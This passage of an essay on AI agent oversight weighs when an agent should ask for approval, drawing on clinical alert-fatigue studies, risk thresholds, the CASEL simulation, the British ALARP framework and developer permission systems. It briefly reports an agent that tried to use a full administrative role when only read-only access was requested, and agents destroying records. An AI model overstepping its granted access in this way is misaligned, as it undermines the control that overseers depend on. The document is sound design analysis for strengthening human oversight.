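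An override is often the right decision. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, examined 23 studies in which reviewers had checked why doctors overrode alerts. The share of overrides judged appropriate ranged from 29.4% to 100%. An override may be appropriate if, for example, the alert warns against combining two drugs that the patient has already taken together without harm. The override rate therefore doesn't measure missed mistakes, and neither does Claude Code's approval rate.

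Alerts also do some good. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* (Bell, Khimji and colleagues, 2025) found that alerts improved prescribing in 58 of 69 studies, including eight of the 13 randomised trials. Most of the studies fell short of the review's quality criteria, but the results are still evidence that people heed some warnings.

The best evidence on how the number of alerts affects responses comes from *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017). The study covered 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York, whose software showed them nearly 1.3 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations. With each additional reminder per visit, clinicians were 30% less likely to accept any given one. Acceptance also fell by 10% for every five-percentage-point rise in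 the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient.

If the 30% fall applied to every added reminder, a clinician would accept 1.4 times as much advice from two reminders as from one, 1.47 times as much from three and 1.37 times as much from four. Six would achieve about as much as one. This calculation stretches the result, because Ancker and colleagues compared clinicians with different average numbers of reminders and did not add reminders to anybody's visits. Within their margin of error, the best number could be anywhere from two to five.

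However, clinicians who saw more patients were no less likely to accept alerts, and acceptance of six newly introduced reminders did not decline over time. Ancker and colleagues also cite an earlier review that found no relationship between the number of alerts and the share overridden, but also a study in which responses to one alert fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. The evidence that people respond badly to many simultaneous or repeated questions is stronger than the evidence that they inevitably tire of a question over months. Asking again about the same deletion, as the outcome-ranking rule requires, may therefore be an especially bad use of the user's attention.

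### How more questions can let more catastrophes through

Suppose an office agent takes 300 actions a day. Ten of them each have a 5% chance of destroying irreplaceable records, and the other 290 each have a 1 in 10,000 chance. The dangerous ones come up at random times. As a simplified version of Anthropic's figures, suppose the user catches 17% of mistakes in the first 50 questions of the day and 5% after that. Over 100 days, the averages are:

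| Rule | Questions | Average catch rate | Catastrophes stopped | Catastrophes that happen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 0 | None | 0 | 52.9 |
| Ask about the ten riskiest actions each day | 1,000 | 17% | 8.5 | 44.4 |
| Ask about everything | 30,000 | 7% | 3.7 | 49.2 |

Asking about everything means 300 questions a day instead of ten, but it stops fewer than half as many catastrophes, because five-sixths of the dangerous actions come up after the fiftieth question, when the user is approving almost anything. Even someone who cares only about preventing catastrophes, and not about the user's time, should therefore choose ten questions over 300. In this example they would do better still with 50, because the catch rate hasn't fallen by then, but the extra 40 questions a day would stop only another 0.07 catastrophes.

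An agent that applied q* = K/(rL) to each action separately would get this wrong. Even at a catch rate of 5%, the threshold for losing the records is 1 in 25,000, so the agent would ask about all 300 actions. Compared with asking 50 questions a day, the 25,000 extra questions would result in nearly five more catastrophes. At $500,000 each, that is a net loss of about $97 per extra question, which the cost of a single interruption does not include.

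The general condition compares what a new question stops with what it lets through elsewhere. Let Q be the average number of catastrophic mistakes among the actions the agent already asks about. Suppose that adding a question lowers the catch rate for all of them from r to r′. If the new question concerns an action with error probability q, it reduces the number of catastrophes only when

q × r′ > Q × (r − r′)

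This condition does not depend on K. When Q is 0.5, a question that lowers the catch rate from 17% to 16.9% prevents more catastrophes than it causes only if the action it asks about has an error probability above about 1 in 340.

Lee-Stronach's defence of the ranking needed a reason to ignore small risks that doesn't involve putting a value on the records, and this provides one. Applied to the whole day instead of to one action at a time, the outcome-ranking rule favours the set of questions that leads to the fewest catastrophes, and that set leaves out most small risks.

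The argument depends on how steeply the user's attention falls and whether the agent can tell which actions are riskiest, both of which a designer can check. If the catch rate after the fiftieth question were above about 16%, instead of 5%, asking about everything would stop more catastrophes than asking about a few actions. The agent's ten questions have to cover at least five of the ten dangerous actions to stop more catastrophes than asking about all 300. Ten questions chosen at random would stop only 0.3 catastrophes in 100 days.

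*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulated the same effect with 125 actions a coding agent might take. The simulated reviewer caught every dangerous action up to a set number of reviews, then became two percentage points less reliable with each further review, down to a minimum of 20%. When the reviewer stayed reliable for 25 reviews, the best policy sent 64% of actions for review and let 42% of the dangerous ones through, compared with 57% when every action was sent for review.

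Turan says the result follows from the assumed fatigue curve and is not a finding about real people. The best review rate was high, at 64%, partly because Turan labelled 83 of the 125 actions as needing approval or blocking. Few office agents would propose dangerous actions that often.

If the designer does not limit how many questions an agent asks, users may do it themselves, with less care. By June 2026, 49.5% of Claude Code's active command-line users had written a rule allowing some commands without a prompt, and 25% of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that user review had contributed to 105 of 290 incident reports. In 80 of those, users had set the agent to act without approval, some of them to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session.

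### Whether a short list avoids the problem

A defender of always-ask lists can reply that a list of irreversible actions might produce only two or three questions a day, too few to tire anybody. This is a good reply, but it accepts the argument for rationing, since keeping the list short is a way to ration questions. It also requires the designer to limit the other questions the user gets. The user may be answering prompts from several agents, and keeping the serious questions to three a day does little to prevent fatigue if they arrive among 200 routine ones.

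Hospitals have tried limiting alerts to the important ones, with mixed results. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* studied 24,849 drug-combination alerts in a system that screened out many unimportant warnings, and doctors accepted 40% of them. Reviewers examined a sample of overrides by the doctors who overrode most often and judged 68.2% appropriate. If the same share of all overrides were appropriate, and every accepted alert had identified a real problem, doctors would have caught about 68% of the real problems. Both assumptions are doubtful, but the figure suggests that professionals answering selected questions in their own field can do far better than Anthropic's testers.

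*Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* reports that prescribers at a teaching hospital overrode 88.2% of 38,409 alerts labelled "very severe". Pharmacists who reviewed overrides recommended a change in only 3.2% of cases, so the prescribers were mostly right to override the alerts. Nearly half the alerts concerned one combination of blood thinners.

The label "very severe" describes how bad the harm would be, and an always-ask list of irreversible actions is likewise based on L, not q. If the agent is nearly always right about deletions, its user will see one correct proposal after another and learn that approving is safe. Even a short list can therefore cause approval fatigue, though more slowly. A designer can reduce this by having the agent resolve the doubts it can before asking, and by adding reversible tools so that fewer actions need to be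 on the list.

People can keep paying attention to narrow alerts for years. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* examined warnings about common painkillers for patients whose genes make them process the drugs slowly. Prescribers accepted 1,479 of the 2,361 warnings (63%), and the yearly rate stayed between 60% and 66% from 2020 to 2024. Acceptance was only 40% when the patient had taken such a drug before, perhaps because the prescriber already had evidence that it was safe.

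### Whether better prompts avoid it

Even the testers who saw the dangerous command early stopped it only about 17% of the time, so prompts need to help users see the mistake, in addition to being rare. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) cites research showing that people habitually accept consent dialogs that look like familiar boilerplate, and that a warning's effect depends strongly on its design.

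Many current prompts give the user little information. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) observes that most approval prompts in released products show a raw command on a single line. In 31 of the incident reports in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, the prompt was uninformative. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever the script contains. For the test accounts, "Permanently delete 212 accounts, nine of which someone used last week?" would be a better question than "Run cleanup.py?" because it gives the user a reason to stop.

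Redesigning alerts has had disappointing results in hospitals, however. *Medication safety alert fatigue may be reduced via interaction design* reviewed four common changes: ranking alerts by risk, offering shortcuts for common corrections, requiring a reason for an override, and tailoring alerts to the user's role as a pharmacist or prescriber. Only the last appeared to make prescribers accept more alerts. An agent could apply the same idea by sending a question about customer records to the person who manages them instead of whoever typed the request.

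Making a prompt harder to dismiss has its own dangers. Bell and colleagues describe a trial of an almost impossible-to-override alert meant to stop doctors from prescribing an antibiotic together with the blood thinner warfarin. The alert delayed the antibiotic for patients who needed it and led doctors to stop warfarin by mistake, and the researchers ended the trial early. A developer can also take the choice away from the user, as Anthropic does with a few kinds of action that its automated check never approves.

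Better wording alone doesn't remove the need to limit questions. If clearer prompts doubled both catch rates in the office example, to 34% and 10%, asking about the ten riskiest actions would stop 17 catastrophes in 100 days, while asking about everything would stop 7.4. Asking about everything would do better only if the design kept people attentive after the fiftieth question.

Designs that reduce the number of prompts have a more direct effect. One design asks for approval of a whole plan, which people seem to read. Another runs the agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can act freely because it can't reach anything outside. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* cites Anthropic's report that sandboxing cut Claude Code's prompts by 84%. The same cut would reduce 300 questions a day to 48, just below the point where the catch rate falls in the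 example. Sandboxing works only if someone has set up the sandbox so that dangerous actions either stay inside it or still produce a question.

Nobody yet knows how many questions a day are too many. *A Late Attempt to Involve End Users* notes that even for drug alerts, there is little evidence on how many irrelevant alerts prescribers can tolerate. A company can measure its own users' catch rate as Anthropic did, by occasionally showing them a wrong proposal that the software will not carry out. If the catch rate is near 17%, about 55 such tests would be enough to estimate it to within ten percentage points, though each test adds a question for users to read.

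## Combining a fixed list with a priced threshold

If users read only the first few dozen questions of the day with any care, the designer has to choose which actions the agent should ask about. Most practical designs combine an always-ask list, which reserves questions for certain kinds of action, with a threshold, which reserves them for the actions with the largest expected losses.

### A short list and a threshold for the rest

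The simplest combination puts a few kinds of action on an always-ask list and applies the single-threshold rule to everything else. If the list contains only permanent deletion, the agent always asks before deleting the test accounts (action C), whatever the probability of error. For the other two actions, it compares the expected harm of acting with the user attention that asking would take. At a 5% chance of error, it reformats the report without asking but asks about the emails.

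The threshold applies to actions that go wrong often enough for someone to test the agent's estimates, and the list applies when the decision would depend on a probability too small to check.

However, the combination treats actions on and off the list inconsistently. Suppose the agent puts the chance of error at 1 in a million for a deletion and 1 in 2,500 for a batch of emails. Asking about the deletion prevents an expected loss of 50 cents, while asking about the emails prevents 80 cents. The agent asks about the deletion because it is on the list and sends the emails without asking, although asking only about the emails would prevent more expected loss for the same minute of attention. A defender of the list can reply that the estimate for the deletion deserves less trust. Testers could support the estimate for the emails with about 7,500 error-free trials, but the estimate for the deletion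 would take 3 million.

### A very large price

Instead of using a list, a designer can put a very high price on catastrophe. If the company raises the price of the records from $500,000 to $50 million, the threshold falls from 1 in 500,000 to 1 in 50 million. Nobody could verify such a small error probability, so in practice the agent always asks before deleting the records. But because the price is finite, the agent can still act when asking is more dangerous, for example when the only disk holding the records is failing. Small risks also add up to the same total however the user divides the request.

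The drawback is that the price applies to every action that could cause the loss. Suppose reformatting a report has a 1 in 20 million chance of corrupting the only copy of the records. At a price of $50 million, that risk alone has an expected loss of $2.50, so the agent has to ask. If all 300 of its daily actions carry the same risk, it asks 300 questions a day, and the user soon approves them without reading. Avoiding this would require a price below $20 million. A fixed list avoids the problem because it covers only the actions it names, not every action that could cause the loss.

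A price set this way also no longer estimates what the records are worth. The manager who believes they are worth $500,000 but enters $50 million has added an unrecorded hundredfold safety margin, and a successor may treat the figure as a valuation.

### The fewest questions within a limit

A company may find it easier to say how many catastrophes it can accept than what one of them costs. It can then look for the rule that asks the fewest questions while keeping the expected number of catastrophes within a limit, B. If the user's answer always stops a mistake, only actions taken without asking can cause a catastrophe. The task is then to

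minimise the number of questions, subject to Σ q ≤ B, summing over the actions taken without asking

Here q is the chance that an action causes a catastrophe. Each question takes the same amount of the user's attention and removes one action's q from the sum, so the agent should ask about the riskiest actions first and stop once the remaining sum is within the limit.

Suppose a company's agents propose actions every month that could destroy irreplaceable records. Ten of them each have a 1 in 100 chance of doing so, 100 have a 1 in 5,000 chance, 1,000 have a 1 in 50,000 chance, and 10,000 have a 1 in a million chance. If the agents take all of these actions without asking, the company can expect 0.15 catastrophes a month.

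| Limit per month | Questions | Least risky action that earns a question | Implied price of a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 10 | 1 in 100 | $100 to $5,000 |
| 0.03 | 110 | 1 in 5,000 | $5,000 to $50,000 |
| 0.02 | 610 | 1 in 50,000 | $50,000 |
| 0.01 | 1,110 | 1 in 50,000 | $50,000 to $1 million |
| 0.005 | 6,110 | 1 in a million | $1 million |

The limit contains a price even though nobody has named one. At a limit of 0.02, the least risky action that earns a question has a 1 in 50,000 chance of catastrophe. The company spends $1 of attention to remove that chance, so it is paying

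$1 ÷ (1/50,000) = $50,000 for each catastrophe prevented

The agent asks about only 500 of the 1,000 actions at this level of risk. It could gain more safety at the same rate by asking about the rest but doesn't, so the price, which economists call a shadow price, is about $50,000. When the agent asks about every action in one group and none in the next, the price lies somewhere between the two groups' figures.

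A manager who values the records at $500,000 should therefore choose the limit of 0.01. Halving the limit to 0.005 would add 5,000 questions a month and prevent one catastrophe every 200 months, or nearly 17 years. The manager would then spend $1 million for each catastrophe prevented, twice the value of the records.

The implied price also changes with the amount of work. If the company doubles all four groups and keeps the limit at 0.01, the agent has to ask 12,220 questions instead of 1,110, and the price rises to $1 million even though the records are no more valuable. The company can prevent this by raising the limit in proportion to the work, but then it is in effect using a fixed price.

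One advantage of a limit over a price is that it can show when questions are not enough. If users stop only 13.6% of mistakes, as Anthropic's testers did, asking about all 11,110 actions would still leave 0.13 catastrophes a month. No list or threshold could then meet any limit in the table, and the company would have to add backups or take away the agent's access.

Minimising the number of questions also ignores ordinary losses, so the agent mishandles the emails just as it does under the outcome-ranking rule. Minimising the combined burden of questions, rework and complaints, while staying within the limit, fixes this.

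### A simulated comparison of gates

In *CASEL*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) compared several of these approaches in a simulation. Each run consisted of 20 actions, and each of the 20 repetitions included 6,000 test runs. Of the actions, 58% only read data, 28% made reversible changes and 14% were irreversible. Before each action, a gate could let the agent go ahead, have software verify the action, run it in a sandbox or send it to a person for approval. The sandbox was available only for reversible changes, and approval only for irreversible actions with serious estimated consequences.

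Three of the gates ranked actions by probability of failure, by consequence, or by the two multiplied together, and gave the highest-ranked actions the strongest check available. CASEL's own rule instead chose the check with the lowest total of

remaining expected harm + weighted computing cost + weighted cost of the person's attention

This is the single-threshold rule with more than two options. The researchers gave every gate the same average computing cost:

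| Gate | Runs with a serious side effect | Mean harm per run | Runs with no failed action | Actions sent for approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 32.76% | 0.428 | 29.48% | 0% |
| Probability alone | 14.75% | 0.184 | 48.79% | 6.9% |
| Consequence alone | 4.38% | 0.136 | 43.54% | 13.8% |
| Probability × consequence | 5.82% | 0.120 | 46.26% | 12.6% |
| CASEL's cost rule | 7.02% | 0.123 | 47.01% | 8.7% |
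| CASEL with a risk budget | 11.82% | 0.167 | 45.82% | 4.3% |

A side effect counted as serious if the failed action had a consequence of at least 0.45 on a scale from 0 to 1. Mean harm adds up the consequences of all the failed actions in a run.

Ranking by consequence alone worked almost the same way as an always-ask list. It sent 13.8% of actions for approval when 14% were irreversible, so it must have asked about nearly all the irreversible ones, however unlikely they were to fail. As a result, it had the fewest runs with a serious side effect. But it caused more harm overall than the product ranking or CASEL's rule, probably because it left less checking for moderate but more likely mistakes. Ranking by probability alone had the most runs without any failure, but more than three times as many serious side effects as ranking by consequence.

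Over 1,000 runs, CASEL's rule needed 780 fewer approvals than the product ranking but had 12 more runs with a serious side effect, or one for every 65 approvals saved. If an approval costs $1 and only serious side effects matter, CASEL's rule is better when a run with a serious side effect costs less than about $65. Compared with the consequence ranking, the break-even cost is about $39. Most companies would pay more than either amount to protect a live database. CASEL's rule compares better on mean harm, which was slightly lower than the product ranking's (0.123 compared with 0.126) when Zhang and colleagues matched the two on computing and attention together.

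The risk budget limited the total estimated harm from unchecked actions in each run. Once that total reached 0.08, the software checked every later action. With the same amount of computing, the share of runs with a serious side effect rose from 7.02% to 11.82%. After the budget ran out, the software checked whatever came late in the run, including low-risk actions, which left less checking for dangerous ones. The estimates were also too low on 54% of the unchecked steps, so the harm from those steps exceeded the budget by 2%. The budget did halve approvals, and for the same number of approvals it led to about as much harm as CASEL's rule. A company that wants to limit total risk should therefore use the limit to set a threshold in advance, as in the monthly example, instead of letting the earliest actions in each run use up the budget.

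Zhang and colleagues assumed, without measuring, that 4% of failures remain after approval, 15% after sandboxing and 42% after verification. They kept these shares fixed however many approvals a person had already given. If real users catch far fewer than 96% of mistakes, and fewer still after dozens of prompts, the gates that rely on approval would be hurt most. When the researchers halved the effectiveness of every check, CASEL's rate of serious side effects rose to 21.0%, which was still below the probability ranking's rate and within 0.6 points of the product ranking's.

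The simulation also had no extreme losses. It capped consequences at 1, and most consequences of reading data were at least 0.02, so the worst action counted at most 50 times as much as most data reads. In the test accounts, the deletion counts 50,000 times as much as the report. The results are useful for deciding how to check ordinary business actions, but they provide little evidence on whether a list or a priced threshold better handles rare disasters, which are the main reason to have a list.

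A further test, closer to the question of asking or acting, made the user's intent unclear in 10% of actions, so that an action could be wrong even if the agent carried it out perfectly. The researchers assumed that verification and sandboxing would catch none of these errors, that approval would catch half, and that a clarifying question would remove 95%. When CASEL could detect the ambiguity and ask, it did so for 9.8% of actions, about two in each run, and serious side effects fell from 19.1% to 8.4% of runs. Without the ambiguity signal, but with the same amount of computation, the figure was 18.5%. The size of the gain follows from the assumptions, but approval requests ("Do you approve this command?") and clarifying questions ("Which accounts do you mean?") do address different mistakes. A list that produces only approval requests therefore needs a separate rule for clarifying questions.

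A system can stay within a limit even when a statistical test can't prove that it does. With 40,000 calibration runs, the lowest limit the researchers' test could certify for the average harm of an unchecked action was 0.014, although the true average was 0.0035.

### Tolerable risk and gross disproportion

Workplace safety in Britain has long combined fixed limits with priced comparisons. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the national regulator, sorts risks into unacceptable, tolerable and broadly acceptable. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, published in 2001, draws the lines for an individual's risk of death in a year:

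| Boundary | Workers | Members of the public |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable above | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Broadly acceptable below | 1 in a million | 1 in a million |

Above the upper line, fairness to the person exposed matters most, and no comparison of costs and benefits can justify the risk. Below it, costs count, but less than safety does. An employer must adopt a safety measure unless the sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. The Court of Appeal set out this test in 1949 in *Edwards v. National Coal Board*. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* (ALARP means "as low as reasonably practicable") contrasts it with ordinary cost-benefit analysis, in which a measure has to be worth more than it costs. Under the gross disproportion test, an employer may have to adopt a measure that costs more than it is worth.

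HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* gives the example of a chemical plant that will run for 25 years and has a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of an explosion that would kill 20 people and injure 340. At 2003 prices, with a death valued at £1,336,800, eliminating that risk is worth £9,283. HSE allows this to be multiplied by a disproportion factor of up to about 10, so the company might reasonably have to spend around £93,000. In effect, a factor of 10 raises the price of a death to £13.4 million.

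HSE has no formula for when a disproportion becomes gross. As a starting point, HSE mentions factors of up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high ones. An agent's designer could add a disproportion factor, D, to the threshold:

q* = K/(D × L)

With a factor of 10 for the deletion, 3 for the emails and 1 for the report, the thresholds become 1 in 5 million, 1 in 6,000 and 1 in 10. These factors make the agent more cautious about large losses, as an inflated price would, but the $500,000 remains an honest estimate and anyone can see how large the safety margin is. A higher factor for losses to outsiders would also give customers some protection from a user in a hurry.

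The framework also contains something like an always-ask list. Most decisions about workplace risk rest on recognised good practice, and an employer can't use a cost-benefit analysis to avoid it without showing that an alternative is at least as effective. Calculation is mainly for complex or novel cases. HSE observes that its upper limits rarely constrain decisions. In 1999/2000 the risk of death in construction was about 1 in 21,000 a year, far below the limit for workers. Good practice and the weighted comparison evidently settle most cases, and the limit is needed only occasionally.

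The limits apply to a person's total risk over a year, so an employer can't meet them by dividing the work into smaller jobs. HSE also considers an accident that kills 50 or more people intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year, even if no individual faces much risk. A company could similarly limit both each customer's yearly chance of losing records and the chance that one mistake destroys thousands of records. HSE continues to weigh costs against benefits below the lower line, so that line is not a cut-off probability.

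The analogy is weakest on the source of the numbers, because HSE can draw on national records of deaths at work, while a company deploying a new agent has little history to go on. Even with those records, HSE warns that some inputs to these calculations may be wrong by a factor of 3 or more, and it expects an employer who rejects a measure to show that the conclusion would hold despite such errors. HSE is reviewing its detailed guidelines for inspectors, but it still relies on the framework and says the framework's principles have not changed.

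### What developers have published

Anthropic's automated check for Claude Code combines fixed rules with judgement. Its "hard denies" are actions it should never approve, such as sending code or passwords to an outside destination. Administrators can add their own. The user can't override a hard deny by saying yes, and has to leave automatic mode or run the command personally. For other actions that no permission rule settles, a model assesses the risk. When it blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer route or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the software starts asking the user for approvals again. On 22 October 2026, Anthropic announced that automatic mode would become the default in most of its Claude apps on individual and team plans.

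A hard deny belongs on a block list rather than an always-ask list, and the difference matters when users catch few mistakes. Suppose the company blocks permanent deletion, and a user who wants it spends ten minutes, worth $10, doing it by hand. At a 5% chance of error, blocking costs $9.50 on average. Asking costs $1 plus the expected loss from mistakes the user misses, which is $21,600 if users catch 13.6% of mistakes. Asking is cheaper than blocking only if the user catches more than about 99.97% of mistakes. This comparison assumes that people make no mistakes when they delete records themselves. Blocking also works only for actions an agent seldom needs, since an agent whose job is to delete records would be useless with deletion blocked.

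An automated check can also reduce the number of questions worth asking. In Anthropic's study, the check stopped 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%, and the human testers stopped only six of the 116 that it let through. If the same proportions held for the test accounts, a question asked after the check would prevent an expected loss of $142 for the deletion and 57 cents for the emails, so only the deletion would still be worth asking about. However, an action based on a misread request may look less dangerous than the planted commands, and both the check and the user might miss it more often. The check can catch some actions that don't match the user's request. At Anthropic, it stopped an agent that had been asked to set up read-only access to billing but tried to use a role with full administrative control.

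Magentic-UI uses its action guard only to determine when the agent should seek approval. The agent also needs approval to visit any website outside a list that the user can set. For help or clarification, the agent follows a written description of the user's role. Mozannar and colleagues wrote this description to minimize interruptions, so it includes an instruction to do as much as possible without the user before asking for help. They chose the wording by trying the system out, since nobody had data showing the right moment to interrupt. Asking only after other attempts have failed may be a poor rule for doubts about the goal, because late questions can be harmful, as in the experiments on missing information.

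OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company wants its models to behave, also combines fixed categories with judgement. The model should follow instructions from users and developers unless they fall into specific categories that call for refusal or a safer answer. For the model's own errors, OpenAI (2025) recommends controlling side effects, expressing uncertainty and staying within bounds. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, an agent with incomplete instructions should fill in the details itself while carefully controlling its effects on the real world. That wording favours action when a mistake would stay contained, but it does not quantify "carefully". Two developers could follow it and set thresholds a thousandfold apart, so a company deploying such an agent still needs its own fixed list and priced threshold.

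### Writing the rule

A designer can put these pieces together in five steps.

1. Write the list. Go through the agent's tools and mark every action that could cause a loss nobody can repair, or that the company has promised never to take without approval. Before adding an action, see whether a backup or a delay would make it reversible, or whether the agent needs it at all. Be suspicious of a list that names commands instead of effects, because a routine database update can destroy data as thoroughly as a deletion. A list that has grown after every complaint and never shrunk is also a bad sign.

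2. Price everything else. Estimate K with recovery time included and L with other people's losses included, and record any disproportion factor separately. Then divide and multiply each estimate by three. If a decision changes, it needs more evidence or a cautious default. Two mistakes to look for are a confidence level that someone copied from another product and a value of L that covers only the user's share of the harm.

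3. Work out the implied prices. For each threshold, calculate K/(r × q*), where r is the catch rate, and show the result to someone who would bear the loss. For each item on the list, divide the cost of its questions by the number of mistakes they stopped. If 10,000 questions about exports stopped two mistakes, each one cost $5,000. This is reasonable for a customer database and absurd for a draft newsletter. When the same loss has very different prices in two parts of the system, moving questions from one to the other will usually prevent more harm.

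4. Count the questions. Run the rule on a month of recorded actions without sending anything to users, and count how many questions each person would have received on their busiest day, including those from other agents. If the total is past the point where people stop reading, remove the questions that avert the least expected loss. Raising every threshold by the same proportion is a poor substitute, because it leaves questions about listed actions untouched, however little they achieve.

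5. Review the logs. Check a sample of the actions that the agent took without asking. If it gave 5,000 of them a 1 in 100 chance of error, about 50 should be wrong, and 200 would mean that its estimates are four times too low. Measure the catch rate with a few harmless planted mistakes. Approvals that arrive within a second or two, standing permissions that users have created to escape the prompts, and serious harm from actions labelled "reversible" all mean that the designer should go back to the list.

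The table below shows how the rules apply to the test accounts if a question costs $1 and always prevents a mistake, reformatting the report has a 1 in 20 million chance of corrupting the only copy of the records, and no email can cause a record to be lost. The percentages and odds are the agent's error probabilities.

| Rule | A at 5% | A at 50% | B at 5% | C at 5% | C at 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
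| Act when 95% sure | Act | Ask | Act | Act | Act |
| Single threshold | Act | Ask | Ask | Ask | Act |
| Single threshold, no estimate below 1 in 1,000 | Act | Ask | Ask | Ask | Ask |
| Outcome ranking | Ask | Ask | Act | Ask | Ask |
| Outcome ranking, cut-off at 1 in 10,000 | Act | Act | Act | Ask | Act |
| Always-ask list alone (deletions and outside messages) | Act | Act | Ask | Ask | Ask |
| Short list (deletions) and a threshold | Act | Ask | Ask | Ask | Ask |
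| Lost records priced at $50 million | Ask | Ask | Ask | Ask | Ask |
| Fewest questions, at most 0.01 catastrophes a month | Act | Act | Act | Ask | Act |
| Threshold with disproportion factors of 1, 3 and 10 | Act | Ask | Ask | Ask | Ask |
| Block list (deletions) and a threshold | Act | Ask | Ask | Refuse | Refuse |
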